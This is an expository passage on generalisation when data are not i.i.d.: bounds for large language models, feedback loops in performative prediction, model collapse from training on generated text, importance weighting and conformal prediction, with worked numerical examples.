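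Company data give more direct evidence of changed relations. TabReD is a collection of large industrial datasets whose test cases come later than their training cases. *TabDivER* (2026) found that models that look up similar past records in these datasets often retrieve ones with outdated outcomes. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, showed that part of the poor performance on TabReD came from the standard training procedure, which reserved the most recent data for choosing between versions of a model, so the model never learned from them. Choosing the reserved cases at random improved the results, especially for models that look up past records.

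Whether to test on later data depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026), which compares models on 142 datasets, gives the example of two analysts with the same file of card transactions. One wants to find undetected fraud among past transactions, so a random split gives the right estimate and a test on later data would understate the model's accuracy. The other wants to block fraud as it happens, so a random split would overstate the model's accuracy.

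## Do generalisation bounds apply to large language models?

Developers train a large language model on text collected up to a cutoff date, and people then use it on text written later. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Its loss on each prediction is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1 bit when p is one half and about 10 bits when p is 1 in 1,000. The training text runs to billions or trillions of tokens, which would be an enormous sample if a bound could treat each token as an independent draw.

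### How training text departs from i.i.d.

Words depend on earlier words over long distances. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how well four models predicted English web text when given more of the preceding text. Uncertainty about the next character was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, which is several pages. Simple counts of character pairs also showed weak correlations across thousands of characters, so the models alone do not explain the long-range dependence. For poems, however, the uncertainty seemed to level off.

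Documents also depend on one another, since websites repost articles and quote each other. If every article in a collection appears ten times, a million documents contain only 100,000 separate articles, and a bound that treats all million documents as independent gives a margin about three times too small. Later text also differs from earlier text, because it describes new events and because models now write some of it. The published bounds mostly account for dependence between words, much less for copying between documents, and hardly at all for changes in text over time.

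### Whole documents as the sample

The simplest approach is to treat documents, rather than tokens, as the samples. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues did this in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), defining the loss on a document as its average loss per token and sampling documents independently. The tokens within a document can then depend on one another in any way.

The class of possible models is still a problem, because GPT-2 Small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. The finite-class bound contains ln M, where M is the number of candidate predictors. There are at most 2^C files of C bits, so a model that fits into such a file belongs to a class with ln M = C ln 2. The bound gives shorter files a larger share of the tolerated failure probability, so the analyst need not fix C in advance:

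R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ),

where m is the number of documents and Δ the range of the loss. That range is infinite for a model that can give a token probability zero. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing, a step they call prediction smoothing. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, no token can cost more than 19 bits.

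Uniform guessing over that vocabulary gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token. Researchers call a bound non-vacuous if it is below this loss, which guessing achieves without any training, and vacuous otherwise.

A short calculation shows why the model has to be compressed. Suppose the training text consists of 9 billion tokens in 9 million documents. GPT-2 Small, stored at 16 bits per parameter, takes up about 2 billion bits, and the penalty in the formula is about 160 bits per token. To reduce the penalty to 2 bits per token, the model would have to be compressed to about 290,000 bits, or 37 kilobytes.

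Rounding the parameters cannot achieve that, so Lotfi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 Small whose parameters are all computed from a much shorter list of numbers using fixed random matrices. Their bound for this model was 12.12 bits, compared with 70.76 for an ordinary GPT-2 Small with rounded parameters. The same method gave bounds of about 12 bits for models with up to 849 million parameters.

The guarantee is real but weak, because a loss of 12.12 bits corresponds to choosing among about 4,500 equally likely tokens. The bound on the error rate of the model's top guess was 96.4%, which guarantees that at least 3.6% of these guesses are right. The compressed model often generated ungrammatical text. Its loss on held-out documents was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model, for which the bound is vacuous.

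Lotfi and colleagues address copied documents by arguing that independence depends on how one samples from a set, not on how similar its members are. This is correct if the population is the collection being sampled. Random draws from a collection full of copies are independent, and the bound then covers further draws from it, many of which will be copies of training documents. The bound is less informative about articles that have not yet been written.

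### Tokens as steps in a martingale

A follow-up paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), treats each token as a data point without assuming that tokens are independent. It uses a martingale, a running total whose next change always has mean zero given everything so far, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The argument for a fixed model h is as follows.

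1. Keep the text before token i fixed and imagine drawing a fresh token from the true distribution of what could follow. Let Zᵢ be the model's expected loss on the fresh token minus its loss on the actual one. Given the earlier text, Zᵢ has mean zero.
2. The proof removes the factors of the exponential moment one at a time, starting with the last token's. Given all earlier tokens, that factor is at most e^(λ²Δ²/8), whatever those tokens were.
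3. The result is Azuma's inequality: the average of m such terms exceeds ε with probability at most e^(−2mε²/Δ²), the same as for independent data.
4. Give each model a share of the failure probability according to its file size, and apply the union bound.

The penalty has the same form as before, but m is now the number of tokens. In the example above, m rises from 9 million to 9 billion, so the file can be a thousand times larger for the same penalty of 2 bits. That size is more than two bits per parameter, which ordinary rounding can achieve.

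Lotfi and colleagues could therefore compute bounds for models that people use, including Meta's LLaMA2 family. They did not know what data Meta had trained LLaMA2 on, so they used Amber, a public dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Unit counted | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Loss from guessing | Bound on top-guess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, specially compressed | Document | 12.12 | 15.62 | 96.4% |
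| GPT-2 Small, rounded | Token | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 Large, rounded | Token | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, rounded to 2 bits | Token | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B, rounded to 2 bits | Token | 4.51 | 14.97 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B, rounded to 2 bits | Token | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

The largest models have the weakest guarantees because their files are larger. If Δ is 18 bits, the formula gives a penalty of about 1.1 bits for LLaMA2-7B and 3.6 for LLaMA2-70B.

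These bounds reflect more than word frequencies. For a Markov chain that predicts each token from the previous one, the best bound was 10.5 bits. With four previous tokens, it rose to 22.4 bits because the table of counts became so large. The bound for GPT-2 Small improved from 11.1 bits with one token of context to 7.9 with four and 7.6 with 1,024.

### New tokens in old contexts

The token-level bound is much tighter than the document-level one partly because it covers only fresh next tokens after contexts already in the data, so it does not apply to new contexts, even ones from the same distribution.

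Suppose, for example, that a certified model is given an extra rule that assigns every token the same probability whenever the text mentions a certain company founded after the training cutoff. Storing the rule adds a few hundred bits to a file of billions. No training document mentions the company, so the empirical risk is unchanged and the bound is practically the same. Yet the model is useless on any document about that company. The document-level bound covers new documents from the old distribution, but it also allows this rule, because documents about the company practically never occur in that distribution.

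Kuznetsov and Mohri's guarantee for drifting series uses the same martingale step, but adds the discrepancy to account for differences between the next case and the past. The token-level bound has no such term because it does not apply to the next case.

Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge the restriction but argue that the bound is still informative. Many different tokens could follow most contexts, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model that had only memorised the actual continuations would do badly on fresh ones. This is a good reason to think the bound rules out pure memorisation. They also report that an estimate of the bounded quantity had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. But that figure comes from GPT-2 models of four sizes, and almost any measure that improves with size would correlate strongly with accuracy across them.

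In some applications, the relevant contexts are old ones. For example, biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence and change the amino acids at certain positions. For a model of antibody sequences with 94 million parameters, the bound was 1.62 bits per amino acid, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

### Tighter bounds and larger models

Azuma's inequality uses only the range of the loss, although most tokens cost far less than the maximum. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, replaced it with an inequality that also uses the measured variation. Let c be the size of the model's file divided by the number of training tokens, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The penalty is then at most

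c ln V + Σ√c + √(2c) + (loss from rounding),

where V is the size of the vocabulary and Σ measures how much the loss varies around what the model itself expects. Azuma's penalty is Δ√(c/2), so its large factor Δ multiplies √c, whereas the large factor ln V now multiplies only c. For a model with one parameter per 20 training tokens, stored at 3 bits each, c is about 0.1. Finzi and colleagues put the total penalty in a typical case at 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits. Added to a training loss of about 2.9 bits, this gives a bound of 5.5 bits.

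Finzi and colleagues evaluated their bound on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, and found that it improved with model size when data grew in proportion. They also estimated from the training curves that the information a model absorbs grows only with about the square root of its number of parameters. If so, c shrinks as models and datasets grow together. But a bound based on this estimate would be better than one based on parameter count only for models above roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters, which are larger than those they tested. Their bound still covers only the loss on newly sampled tokens in contexts from the training data.

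*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of features active inside the network, about 24,000 for GPT-2 Small, instead of the number of parameters. With a calibration set of 200,000, the bounds were 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B. Guessing would give a loss of 17.97 bits for Gemma-2B. With a calibration set of 32,000, the GPT-2 Small bound rose to 20.11 bits and became vacuous.

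The tightest results are for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. They treated each task as an independent draw, as the document-level bound treats each document. Only the change to the base model counts towards the file size, so they needed to keep that change small. They first trained a strong version of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, then trained a second copy to reproduce its skills with only a tiny, coarsely rounded update to the base model.

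The copy kept 84–97% of the strong version's accuracy. In four subject areas, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the copy's measured accuracy and 9–51% above the base model's. But the theorem requires a base model that does not depend on the sampled tasks, and many of these tasks came from public collections that may have been in Qwen's original training text. Zhu and colleagues add that nobody has shown that such small updates would work well enough for models a hundred times larger.

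### Text as a Markov chain

A third approach assumes, like the mixing conditions for time series, that dependence fades over time. A model that sees at most K tokens is a Markov chain whose state is the last K tokens. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) calculated that this chain has about 10^9632 possible transitions for GPT-3, which was trained on about 500 billion tokens. The model must therefore infer almost all of the transitions from other contexts.

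For training text with N tokens, their bound is

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2‖Γ‖ √( b ln(2/δ) / N ).

‖Γ‖ is 1 for independent data and grows with the mixing time, and b depends on the vocabulary, the model's final layer and the smallest probability that a token ever has in real text. The loss is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities and the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities for English, so nobody can calculate either risk. The formula also has no term for the number of models that training chose among, so, like the bound for a single scorecard, it covers a model fixed in advance but not one fitted to the same data.

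Zekri and colleagues tested a related bound on artificial chains, whose true transition probabilities are known. They gave models a sequence of states in the prompt and measured how well the models inferred those probabilities. The errors of Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, as predicted, but those of the Llama 2 models did not.

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* does account for training. For N independent texts of T tokens each, its bound on the average generalisation gap is

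(2B(1 + 2ρ) + ln d) √( τ I / (2NT) ),

where ρ is the context length, d the vocabulary size, B the largest output of the model and τ a measure of mixing time. I is the mutual information between the training data and the trained model, which is small if the model retains little about its particular sample. The factor ρ appears because changing one token affects the predictions of the next ρ tokens as well. In an experiment on short stories, lengthening the context from 2 to 128 tokens lowered the test loss over most of the range but widened the gap between training and test loss. The paper does not calculate the bound for any named model.

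Words in real text depend on one another over long distances, which limits what this approach can gain. If the dependence extends across a whole document, τ is about as large as T. The effective sample size NT/τ is then roughly N, the number of documents, so counting tokens instead of documents no longer gives an advantage.

A Markov chain of fixed order may also be the wrong description of text. If the next token depends only on the last k, two neighbouring passages can share no more information than k tokens hold, however long the passages are. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, 2026) used language models to estimate this shared information in long documents and found that it grew as a power of passage length at every length they measured. A chain that reproduced this growth would need a memory at least as long as the longest passages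 measured. The bound with the factor 1 + 2ρ is then very loose, because ρ has to cover the chain's whole memory.

### Text written after the cutoff

None of these bounds covers a change in the distribution of text, so the loss on later text has to be measured. One way is to use the model to compress documents from different dates. A model that gives the next token probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so the compressed size measures the same loss that the bounds limit. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) found that the original LLaMA and another model compressed text from October 2017 to January 2020, which fell within both training periods, about equally well. LLaMA's compression became much worse on text from after its training cutoff.

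Accuracy on questions can also drop after the cutoff, depending on how researchers write the questions. *Test of Time* (2025) found a drop for fill-in-the-blank questions made from the abstracts of scientific papers, but not for questions that a language model had written from the same papers. The suggested explanation is that models recognise the original wording of abstracts they trained on, and that rewriting removes this advantage. A drop at the cutoff can therefore reflect the absence of memorised wording as well as any decline in skill.

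In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), all nine models tested did worse on puzzles posted after the cutoff than on those from 2020 or earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 66.7% to 60.7%, and Grok 4.7 from 56.5% to 32.0%. Only 56 puzzles were from after the cutoff, and only the three largest drops exceeded twice their standard error. The newer puzzles may also have been harder, particularly for weaker models.

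A model's training cutoff is often unclear. For Gemma 3 27B, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists August 2024 as Google's stated date and November 2023 as the date in the model's response, while its tests placed boundaries at February 2023 and May 2024. Comparing text from before and after a single date can therefore put some documents in the wrong group.

A guarantee for later text is possible if someone collects labelled examples of it. Zhu and colleagues include such a bound, which does not depend on the model's size because the new examples were not used to choose the model. With 1,000 independent questions from the new distribution, the true accuracy is at most about 4 percentage points below the measured accuracy, with 95% confidence. With 56 questions, the margin is 16 points.

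## What happens when predictions change the data?

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a navigation app predicts the fastest way home from a concert after an accident has partly blocked the main road. The app recommends a small country road, and so many drivers follow the recommendation that the road jams and the prediction turns out wrong. Unlike drift with outside causes, such as a recession, this shift would not have occurred without the prediction. Seldin points out that i.i.d. guarantees do not cover such feedback loops.

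Suppose the country road takes 10 minutes when empty and 40 when everyone uses it. If all drivers take it whenever the forecast is below 20 minutes, no published forecast can be correct, because a forecast below 20 leads to a 40-minute journey and any other forecast leads to a 10-minute one. But if the share of drivers who take the road falls steadily from 100% at a forecast of 10 minutes to zero at 40, the journey takes 50 minutes minus the forecast, so a forecast of 25 minutes is correct.

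Forecasts can also help cause the outcomes they predict. A video platform gives more prominence to videos it expects people to watch, which can bring them more viewers. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites evidence that price predictions on the property website Zillow affect sale prices.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting is impossible because forecasts change the outcomes they predict. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome has a limited range and responds continuously to the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain the proof in *Performative Prediction*. A forecast at the bottom of the range cannot be too high, and one at the top cannot be too low. Since the error changes continuously with the forecast,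 it must be zero somewhere in the range.

The proof does not show how to find that forecast. Developers usually retrain on new data, which fails even in the gradual version of the traffic example. If the app forecasts 10 minutes, the trip takes 40. After retraining, the app forecasts 40 and the trip takes 10, so the forecasts keep alternating.

### When retraining converges

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt gave this problem a general form and named it performative prediction. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces data with a distribution D(θ). The model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower risk on D(θ). A developer who retrains a stable model on the data it produced gets the same model.

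Their condition for repeated retraining to converge involves three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε measures the strength of the feedback (it is not a margin of error here). If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is how far one would have to move the cases, on average, to turn one into the other.
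- The strong convexity γ is a minimum curvature of the loss. At a distance d from the best parameters, the slope of the loss is at least γd.
- The smoothness β limits the effect of the data. Moving a case by one unit changes the slope by at most β.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. The proof compares two deployed models, A and B, whose parameters are a distance d apart.

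1. Their data differ by at most εd. At any given parameters, the average slope of the loss on A's data therefore differs from that on B's data by at most βεd.
2. Retrain B on its own data. At the new parameters the slope on B's data is zero, so the slope on A's data is at most βεd.
3. By strong convexity, these parameters are at most βεd/γ from the best ones for A's data, which are the ones that retraining A would find.
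4. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the distance shrinks to zero.

For example, a lender might charge more interest when it predicts a higher risk of default. The higher payments make default more likely, an effect Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe. In a model that measures risk in units of 10 percentage points, the outcome y averages 1 + εθ when the lender predicts θ for everyone. The squared loss (θ − y)² has slope 2(θ − y), so γ and β are both 2 and the condition becomes ε < 1. Squared loss is lowest when the prediction equals the average outcome, so each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ.

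| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2 |
| ε = 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | 7.44 | None |

With ε = 0.5, the prediction converges to 1/(1 − ε) = 2, a default risk of 20%. With ε = 1.2, the same formula gives −5. Retraining would in theory leave a prediction of −5 unchanged, but it multiplies any other prediction's distance from −5 by 1.2. The lender's predictions therefore rise until round 7, when they reach 100%, the highest possible default rate. The model then correctly predicts that every borrower will default.

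### Stable models and optimal models

A performatively optimal model has the lowest expected loss on the data it produces. With ε = 0.5, the stable model predicts a 20% default risk and 20% of borrowers default, which gives an average squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the lender predicted 0%, it would charge the lowest rate and only 10% would default, so the average squared error would be 0.10. The error would be smaller, even though the prediction would be 10 percentage points too low, because the outcomes would be less uncertain.

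Retraining cannot reveal this, because the 20% prediction produces data that fit it perfectly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. A developer can use current data to check whether a model is stable, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between learning, which fits the current data better, and steering, which moves people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Steering lowered the default rate in this example, but with ε = 1.2 the optimal model drives every borrower into default and has a squared error of zero. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the outcomes, but that such predictions are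 often undesirable. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them, and therefore want these predictions to turn out wrong.

### Strong or abrupt feedback

The convergence theorem assumes that predictions influence the data weakly and smoothly. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call such restrictions "patently false in practice". Doctors and schools often intervene when a predicted risk crosses a threshold, which makes the outcome jump at that point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example with no stable model, in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If the feedback is strong but smooth, a stable model exists, but *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) showed that finding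 it can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a game. No efficient general method is known for that problem.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the developer choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. For convex losses, their algorithm finds such a mixture however people respond. In the traffic example with a threshold, the app could forecast just under 20 minutes on a third of evenings and 20 minutes on the rest. The average journey would then take 20 minutes, and no fixed forecast would have had a noticeably lower squared error. Every forecast would still be wrong, by about 20 minutes on a third of evenings and by 10 on the rest.

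The algorithm is also meant to use fewer deployments, since a large platform may be able to replace its model only a few dozen times a year. With earlier methods, the number of deployments grew as a power of 1/tolerance. The new one needs about d × log(1/tolerance), ignoring smaller factors, where d is the number of parameters. With a tolerance of 0.001, that is about 70 deployments for a scorecard with ten weights but about 7 million for a network with a million parameters, so the reduction matters mainly for small models. When εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. This includes the case where εβ/γ is exactly 1, in which ordinary retraining can fail, as it did in the gradual traffic example.

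Another approach penalises large predictions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) adds δθ² to the squared loss, which changes the retraining step to (1 + εθ)/(1 + δ). Retraining then converges if |ε| < 1 + δ. For ε = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the lender's predicted default risk settles at 33%, but 50% of borrowers then default.

Hardt argues that predictions can still rank items correctly when their level is wrong. On a video platform, a video's quality could determine its final rank even if the platform's display influences clicks nine times as much as quality does. This argument requires the feedback to be equally strong for every video. Suppose one video has quality 1 and feedback of strength 0.9, and another has quality 2 and feedback of strength 0.5. By Hardt's formula for unequal feedback, retraining without a penalty settles on predictions of 10 and 4, which puts the worse video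 first.

### Models trained on the output of earlier models

Language models change their own future training data because people publish what the models write. Hardt analyses a loop in which a share λ of each new training set comes from the current model and the rest from people. With unlimited data, each round multiplies the difference between the model and human text by λ, which plays the same role as ε in the lending example. The difference therefore shrinks towards zero for any λ below 1. If λ is 1, nothing corrects the model's errors, and with limited data every round adds new ones.

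When models train on the output of earlier models, rare cases disappear first. Suppose a phrase makes up one in 1,000 examples, and each generation trains on 1,000 examples drawn from the previous one. The first sample has a 37% chance of missing the phrase, and a model that only reproduces its training examples cannot bring it back. In the long run, all the examples become identical. Common content lasts much longer than rare content. In this simple model, the probability that two random draws differ takes about 700 generations to halve.

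Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called this process model collapse and tested it on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles, had it continue each 64-token passage with 64 more tokens, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They measured perplexity on real articles, which fell from 115 to 34 after fine-tuning on real text. A perplexity of 34 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as hard as guessing among 34 equally likely tokens.

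Training only on generated text worsened performance, a change the paper reports as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Even if that phrase means a loss of 28 points, the later models still predicted Wikipedia text much better than the original OPT-125m did. The decline was minor when each generation also received a random tenth of the real text. The text the models generated was more alarming than their average scores. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

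Sampling error alone would probably not have caused such a fast decline. Shumailov and colleagues also attribute error to networks that cannot represent the true distribution and to training that does not find the best fit. They generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so it would tend to leave out rare wording even if the model were perfect.

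### Adding data instead of replacing it

In the main experiment, each generated dataset replaced the previous one. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that new text on the web is usually added to the old text. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model then generated a dataset of the same size, which either replaced the existing data or was added to it. The table shows the loss on held-out stories.

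| Model | First generation | Fourth, adding data | Fourth, replacing data | Tenth, replacing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, favouring likely words when generating | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not tested |

The second row supports the suspicion about beam search, since favouring likely words greatly sped up the decline. The slight improvement from adding data may come from longer training, because the later models had more data and took more training steps. But dataset size does not explain the whole difference, because the fourth GPT-2 model had a loss of 2.18 when generated data replaced the old data and was increased to the same total size. For a network that generated faces, adding data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses became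 rarer.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression. If the first model's squared error is 1, the error after n generations is n when data replace one another. When data accumulate, it is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The i-th batch makes up 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise enters the estimate with weight 1/i and the squared error with weight 1/i². After 100 generations, the error is 100 with replacement and 1.63 with accumulation.

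The error is therefore bounded, but adding the 99 generated batches made it 63% higher than training on the original data alone. A hundred real batches would have cut the error to about 0.01. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as a risk much higher than the same amount of natural data would give. The accumulating model has collapsed by that definition, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for errors that grow without limit.

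### How much new human data is enough?

Recent work adds fresh human data in each round. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a model that estimates the mean and covariance of a normal distribution from a growing pool, without knowing which examples are real. They proved that its estimates converge to the truth exactly when the sum over all rounds of

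(expected number of new real examples) / (size of the pool)

is infinite. Hardt found the same criterion for next-token prediction with unlimited data. If all batches are the same size, a constant 1% of real data is enough. The real share may even shrink like 1/log t, where t is the number of rounds, but not like 1/√t.

Convergence can be very slow, however. Turgeman and Tirer showed that the estimated mean converges at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is generated, and ever more slowly as the generated share approaches 100%. In Hardt's version, the distance from human text after t rounds shrinks like t^(−r), where r is the real share of each batch. If 10% of each batch is real, halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already been run. A developer who discarded the old pool and trained only on the newest batch would halve it in seven rounds.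 So when fresh human text keeps arriving, retaining old generated text can slow the recovery. This calculation ignores sampling error, which a larger pool helps reduce.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a finding by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The apparent conflict with Turgeman and Tirer's result can be explained by where the synthetic data come from. If a fixed share of the data always comes from the same flawed model, that model's errors keep the same weight however large the dataset becomes, but in Turgeman and Tirer's loop the generated data improve along with the model.

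Researchers now broadly agree about the extremes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and the theory above shows how a steady supply of real data prevents it. Researchers are less certain how severe collapse is between these extremes. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2025 arguing that the severity depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training. The experiments with known proportions of real and synthetic data used small models, and developers who collect text from the web do not know how much of it people wrote, because nobody can yet detect generated text reliably.

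## What can be guaranteed without assuming i.i.d. data?

Developers often do not know where their data came from or how much future cases will differ from it. They can still get some guarantees by replacing the i.i.d. assumption with a weaker one or by accepting less than a bound on future risk. The table compares the main options.

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Only the inputs shift, and the ratio of new to old frequencies is known and limited | An accurate estimate of the risk on the new distribution |
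| Split conformal prediction | Past and future cases are exchangeable | A range that contains the true answer with a chosen probability |
| Conformal prediction with fixed weights | Nothing | The same, minus a penalty for departures from exchangeability |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Nothing, but each answer must arrive before the next prediction | Ranges that contain the true answer at the chosen rate in the long run |
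| Online learning with experts | Nothing, but each loss must arrive before the next prediction | A total loss close to that of the best expert in hindsight |

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, a lender can correct its empirical risk by giving more weight to the types of applicant that have become more common. If past applicants have distribution Q and future ones P, a loan with features x gets the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), and the weighted empirical risk is

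R̂_w(h) = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) × (loss on loan i).

The expected weighted error is exactly the risk under P, because Q(x) times P(x)/Q(x) is P(x). In the earlier example, a scorecard erred on 10% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed applicants, and the mix changed from 80–20 to 50–50. The weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for salaried applicants and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the self-employed. The weighted error rate on the old loans is then 0.8 × 0.625 × 10% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 30% = 20%, which is the scorecard's risk on the new mix.

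Unequal weights make the estimate noisier, reducing the effective sample size to

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In the example, the effective sample size is 64% of n, so 10,000 loans count as 6,400. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) showed that this share approaches 1/E[w²] as n grows, and that adding features cannot raise the limit. If ten independent features each shifted as much as employment status does here, the share would be 0.64^10, so 10,000 loans would count as about 115.

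Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved that if no weight exceeds M, the margin for a single predictor is at most M times the i.i.d. margin:

|R(h) − R̂_w(h)| ≤ M √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

This can be too pessimistic, since the largest weight may apply to only a few loans. Their sharper bound depends mainly on the average squared weight:

R(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + √( 2 E[w²] ln(1/δ) / n ) + 2M ln(1/δ) / (3n).

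Suppose the self-employed made up only 1% of past applicants but will make up half of future ones. Their weight is 50, and E[w²] is about 25. With 10,000 past loans and 95% confidence, the sharper bound gives a margin of 0.13, while the one-sided version of the simpler bound gives 0.61.

The weights often have no upper limit, for example when the inputs follow a normal distribution whose mean has shifted. Cortes and her co-authors proved a guarantee for such cases that requires only a finite E[w²]. The margin shrinks like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes about six times as much data instead of four. If E[w²] is infinite, a few extreme cases can dominate the estimate. In one of their simulations, the classifier's error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 examples when the training inputs were 0.3 times as spread out as the target inputs, but learning succeeded when the ratio was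 0.75. Weighting also cannot help with types of applicant that a lender always rejects.

In practice the lender must estimate the ratio too. It can do this by training a classifier to tell new applicants from past ones, which requires the new applicants' features but not their outcomes. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that an estimated ratio can match chosen averages of the new population and still be very large for rare past cases, which makes the weighted risk unstable.

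Some shifts do not need correcting. If loan applicants switch to a different web browser, and browser choice is unrelated to whether they repay their loans, weighting for it adds noise without removing any bias. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore train a network to compress the inputs into a few features that predict the outcome, then estimate the ratio for those features alone. Their theory requires the compressed features to keep everything relevant to the outcome. For moderately smooth functions, the error bound then shrinks like n^(−1/(2+d)) instead of n^(−1/(2+p)), where p is the number of original inputs and d is the number of compressed features. With p = 20 and d = 2, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of about four million times as much.

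Training may not need weights, since a flexible enough scorecard can learn the right rule without them. Weights help when the class of scorecards is so simple that improving accuracy on one type of applicant reduces it on another. Jiao and colleagues cite results in which unweighted learning achieves the best possible rate. The lender would still need the weights to estimate its risk on future applicants.

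### Conformal prediction

Importance weighting corrects an average loss, whereas conformal prediction gives a range of answers for each new case and guarantees its coverage, the probability that the range contains the true answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) begins with the split version, which works as follows for 90% coverage.

1. Fit any model to one part of the past data.
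2. On the other n past cases, record the absolute error of each prediction.
3. Sort these errors and let q be the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, give the range from the model's prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

With n = 999, q is the 900th smallest error. If the 999 cases and the new one are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This 90% coverage holds for any model and any shape of distribution, but a poor model gives wide ranges.

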